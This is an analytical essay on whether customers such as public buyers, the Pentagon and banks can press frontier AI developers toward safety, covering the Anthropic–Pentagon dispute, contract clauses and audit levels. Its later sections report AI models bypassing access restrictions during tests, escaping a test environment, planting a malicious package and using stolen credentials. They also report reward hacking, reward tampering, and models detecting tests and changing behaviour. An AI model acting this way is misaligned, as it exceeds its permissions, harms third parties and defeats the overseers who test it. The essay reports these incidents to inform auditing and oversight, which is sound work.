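Public purchasing gives a rare look at how suppliers answer customers' direct questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, publishes the AI FactSheet. This form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them.

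Suppliers were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. But 21 forms included no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If nine out of ten test questions were about opening hours, a city's chatbot could score 90% and still get every question about benefits wrong.

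Suppliers' answers about training data were just as vague. One said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", and another said it had collected its data with "proprietary methods".

The interviews help explain why. The coalition puts many completed forms in a searchable public register, so suppliers treat them partly as advertising. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete. Each city has to judge the quality of the answers itself, and many lack the staff to do so, so agencies often rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates instead.

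This evidence is mainly about smaller suppliers, not frontier AI developers. None of the suppliers interviewed had more than 200 staff, and some of the forms passed responsibility to the third parties whose technology the supplier used. A city that buys a permit-checking tool built on a large developer's model may therefore have no direct contract with anyone who can answer its questions about how the model was trained.

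Buyers could still get more from such forms by asking narrower questions. "What was the error rate, on which data set?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "How do you measure performance?" They could also accept some answers in confidence, which would make it less risky for suppliers to admit a weakness. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation, followed by tests or outside evaluations. A city privacy specialist told them that one supplier had answered openly, if imperfectly, because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha".

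### The Pentagon and Anthropic

As a customer, the US government has far more power than a city. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. The San Francisco court's ruling sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

By the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and Claude had FedRAMP authorization at the highest level. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

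Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could rely only on the contract, because it could not see or block the military's prompts.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put a similar provision into every contract for AI services.

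Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough from surveillance, because AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

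The department argued that the armed forces answer to the president and the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company whenever they needed an exception, which would be poorly suited to an emergency.

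Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but told it to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

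Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the ban on contractors put much more money at risk. Clothing brands in Bangladesh multiplied their leverage by agreeing to exclude the same factories. Hegseth tried to get the same effect by ordering other customers to exclude Anthropic too.

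#### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two laws. Anthropic (2026), in a brief to the Washington appeals court, explains that it had to challenge the designations in two courts because the statutes are separate. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March. The Washington court refused to suspend the other on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

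On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The law behind the designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not access or alter a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

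Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. A customer can therefore still refuse to buy from a developer because of its safety terms. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

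The Washington court upheld the second designation on 25 September by 2 votes to 1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

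Katsas described a real danger to the customer's own soldiers, because a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment could get people killed. But any supplier's model can behave unpredictably, and Anthropic's two disputed limits were contract terms, which can't switch a model off. The majority's stronger argument is that judges should be slow to overrule a defence secretary on whom to trust in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports the same concern at the May hearing, where Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

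On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

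Anthropic says the Washington designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but civilian agencies have resumed buying from it. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded its agreement with the company on 27 October, giving federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase. GSA negotiated the discount while another part of the government was defending its right to exclude the product.

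### The federal contract clause

GSA's March draft would have written something close to the Pentagon's demand into civilian contracts. It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though the supplier would not have had to retrain its model to comply.

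Yet the same draft also contained several requirements that safety advocates might favor. It required suppliers to give agencies a way to oversee and interrupt the system, and to let agencies run their own automated tests on it, including safety tests. Suppliers also had to report within seven days any change that weakened the model's guardrails in ways that affected lawful use.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Law firm Crowell & Moring's comparison of the drafts, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), reports that the June version dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. The government could use the model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. The new version also confirmed that suppliers did not have to hand over source code, trade secrets or model weights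 (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

The suppliers had therefore changed the customer's terms, even though the customer was the US government. Their other objections had less to do with usage limits. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were unhappy about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about a rule that models follow "unbiased AI principles".

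GSA issued the final wording at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", an exception to GSA's purchasing regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final wording keeps the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails and the right to run tests. The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. The final wording mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty.

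The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This could still cause disputes over usage limits. But neither Will nor the Wiley alert lists the return of the broad licence among the changes after June, so the clause seems to leave developers more room than the Pentagon's contracts do.

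The notice requirement is probably the most interesting part for safety, because it makes a developer tell a large customer when a model becomes less restrained. But it is weak, because the developer can loosen the guardrails first and report the change a few days later, and because the clause covers only models that agencies buy, not those the developer keeps to itself.

### Buyers who ask for more protection

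Some public buyers ask developers and their resellers for more protection. California's 2024 guidelines tell state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before they buy it. In Europe, a group of public purchasing experts supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI, last updated in 2025. For high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, the clauses cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies can choose whether to use them.

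These requirements do protect some outsiders. For example, a person whose benefit claim goes through an AI system has no contract with the supplier and no say in the purchase. Governments have a reason to care about such people that a private company might lack, because those people vote and can sue. But the requirements address unfair or mistaken decisions and contain little about models that help someone build a weapon.

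American agencies also test models before using them. Before the military installs each new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers run security tests and compare the model's answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so they avoid the main weakness of SOC 2, where the supplier picks and pays the examiner. Federal guidance from 2025 requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

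Buyers' tests have limits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models can increasingly detect testing and adjust their behaviour. Buyers also test mainly for what they need. The military can test whether Claude analyses intelligence reports accurately, but it has little reason to find out whether a criminal could misuse the commercial version.

### Which way do customers push?

Customers now push developers hard on data protection and fairly hard on reliability. Some of this pressure should also reduce severe risks. An AI agent that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's database, so customers have a selfish reason to pay for models that follow instructions. Better security for customers' data may also make models harder to steal, although the data and the models are often kept in different systems.

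Customers mostly press for fewer limits on what a model will do. A customer bears the whole burden of a refusal but only a tiny share of the harm it might prevent. The CDC's complaint, the Pentagon's ultimatum and GSA's first draft all fit this pattern, though they differ greatly in scale. All three come from a single US administration, and there is much less evidence of what private companies ask for in their contracts, because few publish the terms.

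The Pentagon's demand was also limited to freedom in how the military used Claude. Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to test its models less or guard them less carefully, and a developer could accept "all lawful uses" while still testing and guarding its models well. Someone who trusts the law and the military's own rules more than a company's judgement could think the demand entirely compatible with safety.

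Even so, other developers have reason to notice what happened. A tanker owner that goes beyond the legal minimum can win business from the oil companies, whereas Anthropic lost its largest military customer by insisting on limits stricter than the law, and a competitor had an agreement with that customer by the end of the day. In March, however, a group of the competitor's employees joined Google employees in filing a brief in support of Anthropic in the Washington case.

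## Do frontier AI markets give customers the same leverage?

OpenAI and Anthropic now earn most of their money from businesses, many of which could leave at short notice, so enterprise customers have leverage. But they have much less reason to use it to reduce catastrophic risks, and they don't yet have a good way to check whether a developer has reduced them.

### How much do developers depend on their customers?

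OpenAI started 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August businesses were ahead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Anthropic depends on businesses even more. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Google depends less on such customers because its parent company still earns most of its money from advertising.

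Figures on each developer's share of the market are less reliable. The most widely quoted come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic and so gains if Anthropic appears to be leading the market. Menlo estimated that in 2025 Anthropic had 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, is better evidence of how far Anthropic depends on its customers, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

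Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). The top five together provided about 25%, or roughly $8.3 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. OpenAI (2026) reports that more than two million businesses use its products.

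A developer can therefore lose almost any single customer without much financial harm. Even the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than the company earned on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon and Google could have far more leverage. They resell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and 48% of its revenue in those nine months came through them. The prospectus evidently counts those cloud customers as Anthropic's customers, since otherwise Amazon or Google would account for well over 10% of revenue. If Amazon refused to offer a model that failed a safety test, many companies would lose their usual way of buying it. An oil company uses similar power when it closes its berths to a ship that fails inspection.

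But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) puts its holding at $74.2 billion, based on a February valuation that has since more than doubled. Anthropic has also agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. The investment gives Amazon a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin Anthropic, which may be a stronger reason than any ordinary customer has. It also gives Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, and excluding Claude would cut Amazon's own sales. Google is an investor too, but it sells competing models, so a court might suspect it of trying to hurt a rival if it excluded Anthropic on safety grounds.

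### Where else could customers go?

An oil company that turns down a tanker can choose from thousands of others, but a bank that turns down a frontier AI developer has perhaps two or three alternatives. If none of them meets its requirement, the bank has to drop the requirement or do without frontier AI. Federal agencies faced a milder version of this problem with Microsoft's government cloud. Having few suppliers also has an advantage, because only a handful of companies would have to adopt a norm, and once two had accepted it, customers could leave a third that refused.

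Customers seem to move their spending when model quality changes. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, reports that OpenAI trailed Anthropic among businesses in the first half of 2026, but that its revenue growth sped up in the third quarter as it released new products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models, although Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% over the previous quarter. In Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, so customers may shift their new spending more readily than they leave a supplier altogether. A programmer can often replace one model with another in an afternoon, but the company then has to test all its software again.

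Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps the data customers send to its Fable model. Customers usually want developers to delete their data quickly, but a developer that keeps prompts for longer has a better chance of spotting misuse. A requirement to delete data quickly would therefore protect customers but could leave outsiders less safe.

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or end their use with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of how much it sells. By November its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion. This should make Anthropic eager to keep customers, and it has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Customers who sign give up their threat to leave, so they have more leverage to ask for safety terms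 before signing.

For now, a shortage of computing capacity weakens customers' leverage. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost it significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. When a developer has more demand than it can serve, it can replace a customer that leaves. Losing a customer might even save Anthropic money by letting it stop renting its most expensive machines.

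The shortage may not last. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's sales growth has stalled, and describes a memo in which OpenAI's president made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal. A company with that goal will listen to its customers, but their loudest complaint in 2026 has been about cost, which OpenAI's chief executive called "the most fair criticism of AI so far" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). And if earlier revenue counts for more, managers will resist any requirement that delays a new model.

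Developers can also fund themselves with investors' money, which few tanker owners could do to the same extent. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account, and then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so other shareholders can't easily force them to give in to a customer. This could help Anthropic keep a safety limit that customers dislike, but it would make it just as easy to refuse a stricter one that they want.

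Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another option. This helps customers bargain over price, and helps even more if they want fewer restrictions, because whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards. It is also hard to punish the makers of these models by exclusion, as brands in Bangladesh could do to a dangerous factory, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. If large customers imposed costly requirements on Anthropic and OpenAI, some of the less careful customers would probably move to open-weight models. That shift should be limited as long as these models are less capable than the best closed ones and many Western companies distrust the Chinese firms that make the strongest of them.

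### What would a catastrophe cost the customer?

Many AI failures would hurt the customer. An AI agent might delete a database, reveal patients' records or approve a fraudulent payment. Courts often hold the customer responsible for such mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

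A catastrophe would be different. If terrorists used a model to help them make a biological weapon, nobody would be likely to sue or blame a bank that rents the same model, because the bank had nothing to do with the attack. When the *Erika* sank, public anger turned on the customer, Total, partly because Total was famous and the ship's owner was obscure. AI developers are at least as famous as most of their customers, so they would probably take the blame themselves. That gives developers a good reason to be careful, but it gives customers little reason to check that they are.

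The bank would suffer along with everyone else if a pandemic closed its branches, but its choice of supplier would hardly change the chance of a pandemic. If it paid more for a safer developer and other customers didn't, it would bear the cost while everybody shared the small benefit. Cyberattacks come closest to an exception, because banks and hospitals are likely targets for criminals who use AI. Even then, the criminals might use a model that the victim had never bought.

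A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, could give some customers a stronger reason to care about safety. A company that builds an AI model into a medical device could have to compensate injured patients, which should make it test the device carefully. But the directive wouldn't make the company ask whether the developer keeps terrorists from misusing the same model. A judge who went as far as the French courts did with Total would have to hold a customer liable for picking a careless developer, even though the customer's own use of the model had harmed nobody. That seems unlikely, because Total's cargo was on the ship that sank, while the customer's use of the model would have no such connection to a terrorist attack.

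Insurers are making some customers bear more of their own losses. In 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from business policies, and Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company without cover has more reason to vet its AI supplier. But an exclusion matters only for losses that would fall on the company, and the company would owe nothing to the victims of somebody else's attack.

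Bank supervisors look more promising. They already require banks to vet important suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. Supervisors are responsible for the whole financial system, so they have a reason to care about an AI-assisted attack on many banks at once. They could tell banks to ask AI developers how well their safeguards resist criminals. The banks would then be passing on a government's demand, much as the Defense Department does with charter airlines. Supervisors seem unlikely to ask about biological weapons, which are further from their usual concerns.

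### What could a customer check?

A tanker inspector can measure a ship's electrical insulation in megohms, but nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Developers and government institutes do test related capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or give expert help with dangerous biology, and they hire specialists to try to bypass its safeguards.

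Customers could require a model to pass a misuse test, for example that specialists given 100 hours cannot get it to give instructions for making a nerve agent. A failure would be clear, and outside testers could check the result through ordinary access to the model, if the developer permitted it. But there is no agreed passing score, and a model that passes might still help someone who tries for 200 hours. A pass also would not show how much less likely a disaster had become.

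Models change much faster than ships. Oil companies can use a tanker inspection for about six months, whereas Mowshowitz names four Anthropic models to explain a single weak quarter. An annual certificate would soon apply to models that no auditor had seen. Testers would have to examine each important release and keep many of their questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train the model to answer them. Tanker inspectors began varying their questions in response to a similar problem.

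Some of the relevant facts are known only to the developer. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The warning is based on internal estimates, which a customer could ask for but would have trouble judging.

### Who would play the part of the oil companies?

About 250 companies each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic, roughly the number of clothing brands that signed the Accord in Bangladesh. But AI's large customers have less in common than the oil companies, which hired similar ships, feared similar spills and already had a trade association. They include banks, drug makers and software firms, which have different concerns.

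Some of the largest customers may also be poor leaders for a safety campaign. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports some investors' guess that Anthropic's two biggest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are programming tools that also offer rival developers' models. If the guess is right, Anthropic's two biggest customers could move their business quickly, but their own users choose tools mainly for quality and price.

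Large banks seem the best candidates to audit AI developers jointly. European banks and insurers already audit cloud companies together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, so they have some experience of inspecting a supplier themselves rather than relying on an auditor it has picked. If each bank then decided for itself whether to buy, as oil companies do with tankers, the legal risk would be fairly small. The first audits would no doubt cover the banks' own data and what happens if the service fails. Questions about severe misuse could follow, especially if supervisors wanted the answers.

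An optimist could add that developers might welcome a joint demand. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic would accept resident outside evaluators even if no other developer did, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. A requirement from most large customers would apply to all developers at once, so a careful developer would be less afraid of losing business to a careless one. Customers would have only a few developers to persuade. Those developers have reputations and share prices to protect, and many of their customers are regulated companies that routinely vet suppliers. The oil companies and clothing brands acted only after disasters, so AI customers' current lack of interest in severe risks doesn't prove that they will never act.

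Waiting for an accident is dangerous because the first one might be far worse than an oil spill. Tanker accidents were frequent enough to teach customers what to check, and none of them threatened whole societies. A smaller AI disaster might lead customers to act together in time, but only if the public blamed them as well as developers. Some requirements would also cost a developer more than the revenue its customers could threaten to withdraw. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, so it would probably give up a great deal of revenue before it agreed to stop that work. For catastrophic risks, the pessimist seems to have the better case.

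### A worked example

Some invented but plausible numbers help separate leverage from motive. Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $60 billion and keeps half of it after the cost of serving its customers. Its five largest customers each account for 5% of revenue. Together they demand outside testing and stronger safeguards that would cost the developer $2 billion a year, and they have a 50% chance of finding out if it doesn't comply.

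If all five left, the developer would lose 25% of its $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a year. Its expected loss from refusing is half of that, $3.75 billion, so it complies. The result is fragile, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of complying | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.75 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Customers have only a 20% chance of finding out | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | No |
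| A shortage of computing lets the developer replace two-thirds of the lost profit | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The package also delays new models, at a cost of $5 billion a year | $3.75 billion | $7 billion | No |

In the last case, customers would need to account for about 47% of the developer's revenue to succeed. Resales by Amazon and Google together make up about that share of Anthropic's revenue.

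The five customers might have no financial reason to demand the package, even though the developer would agree to it. Suppose the package cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The package is then worth $5 billion a year to the world, more than twice its $2 billion cost. If the developer spreads that cost over all its sales, prices rise by 3.3%, and each of the five pays $100 million more on its $3 billion bill, plus $10 million for a shared inspection. If each customer would suffer 1% of the damage, or $10 billion, its expected loss falls by only $50 million a year, less than half the extra $110 million it would pay.

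The calculation changes if the same testing also prevents ordinary failures, such as agents deleting files or leaking data. Each customer would then gain if the package saved it more than $60 million a year in such losses, or 2% of what it pays the developer.

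## Can customers reach what AI developers do in-house?

Customers can probably influence little of what AI developers do in-house. The important exception is flaws in training that would make the model they buy worse, which they have a selfish reason to care about. They have much less reason to care how well a developer guards an unreleased model, or how closely it supervises the AI agents that write its code and run its experiments.

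Some of the gravest dangers may arise from what developers do in-house. Thieves could copy a model before the developer has sold it to anyone. An AI agent with wide access inside the company could tamper with research or weaken the systems that monitor it. Anthropic uses the term "sabotage risk" for the chance that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A bank that tests only the finished product would learn almost nothing about either danger.

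### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives several examples. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

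Earlier incidents were more serious. In a hacking exercise before its release, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercise had left the connection open by mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed before they were told.

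Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents too. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents involving six model runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

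The cause, an open internet connection, was much easier to check than the transcripts. Anyone who had tried to load a web page from inside the test environment would have found it. So at least some in-house hazards, like the lockable gates in Bangladesh's factories, are easy to find if someone gets inside to look.

### How earlier customers got past the product

Oil companies and clothing brands could change how their suppliers operated because their inspectors could get on site, many of the hazards were easy to see or measure, and the public would blame the customer for a disaster. Customers achieved less where one of these conditions was missing.

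All three conditions are weak in AI. Customers need the developer's permission for access, and many of the hazards are hidden in code and logs. The headlines about July's break-ins named Anthropic rather than its customers. After Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Customers had less reason to react because their own systems had not been harmed.

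Training is the exception because, as with a turbine disc, flaws in the process cause flaws in the product the customer receives. Developers train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success. If a model can get the reward by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere, for example by making a customer's software appear to pass a test that it should fail.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its task environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings.

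Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to see what would happen. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. A customer therefore has good reason to ask how a developer finds environments that allow cheating and how many it has had to fix, and the answer would also matter to outsiders.

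### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed having outside auditors work inside AI developers. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a favourable result for one product can be misleading. A developer might control its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions. It might also protect the product from hackers but leave the model's weights, which thieves could run without any safeguards, on a poorly secured server.

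The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors check for themselves rather than take on trust. The cost figures are very rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with and without safety filters; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most internal use; anything the company hides |
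| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff in several departments | Careless work, and policies that staff don't follow | Undisclosed models, and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
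| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. When they wrote, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon.

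The audit level matters a great deal for in-house dangers, because an AAL-1 audit covers one system and provides little information about how the company treats the others. If customers ask only for "an audit", developers will have a strong incentive to offer AAL-1, much as a start-up whose customer wants a SOC 2 report looks for a cheap one. Customers who care about internal use would have to insist on at least AAL-2.

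Customers should be able to afford an audit. If the about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic split a $5 million audit equally, each would pay $20,000, less than 0.2% of its annual spending with the company. The audit would also take up the developer's staff time and put its secrets at risk, and these effects are harder to estimate.

#### Where the demand would come from

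An audit saves buyers the trouble of judging the technology themselves, and it could help them show that they took reasonable care if someone later sues them. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence.

Demand for audits from customers and insurers may not extend to what AI developers do in-house. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritize selling to businesses, and some may not sell to anyone for a while. Insurance is most likely to work for losses from using AI, and less likely to cover the very uncertain risks of developing it. So the insurers who are supposed to create demand for audits may have little interest in the in-house dangers that only an audit could reveal.

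### Has anyone done such an audit?

Outsiders have examined an in-house danger in a limited way. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR also agreed to investigate the hacking incidents. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. This level of access looks closer to AAL-2, although the investigation covers particular incidents and not the whole company.

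SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the audits themselves. A new Illinois law goes further by requiring frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

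Governments and the developers themselves are behind most of this activity, and there is no clear public example of a customer requiring such an audit before buying. Private contracts are mostly secret, so a bank may well have asked for an audit without outsiders knowing. European banks could perhaps use their legal rights to inspect critical technology suppliers, though those rights exist to protect the banks' own services.

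### What developers disclose about internal use

A customer that can't get an audit might rely on what developers already have to disclose. Published policies and laws now cover some internal use of AI, but regulators often see more than customers do.

| Policy or law | What it covers in-house | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk reports every three to six months, including the risk that a model misuses its access inside an organisation | The public gets a redacted version, and some outside reviewers see more |
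| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | How large developers manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight | The public sees the general policy, and a state office receives confidential summaries of the assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California's law | The public sees the general policy, and state officials receive incident reports |
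| The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Risk assessment and security for models that developers sell in the EU, including before release, but little on models they only use themselves | Mainly the EU's AI Office |

Other developers' policies also cover some internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches its highest risk category. Google's 2025 framework calls for a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In both cases the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

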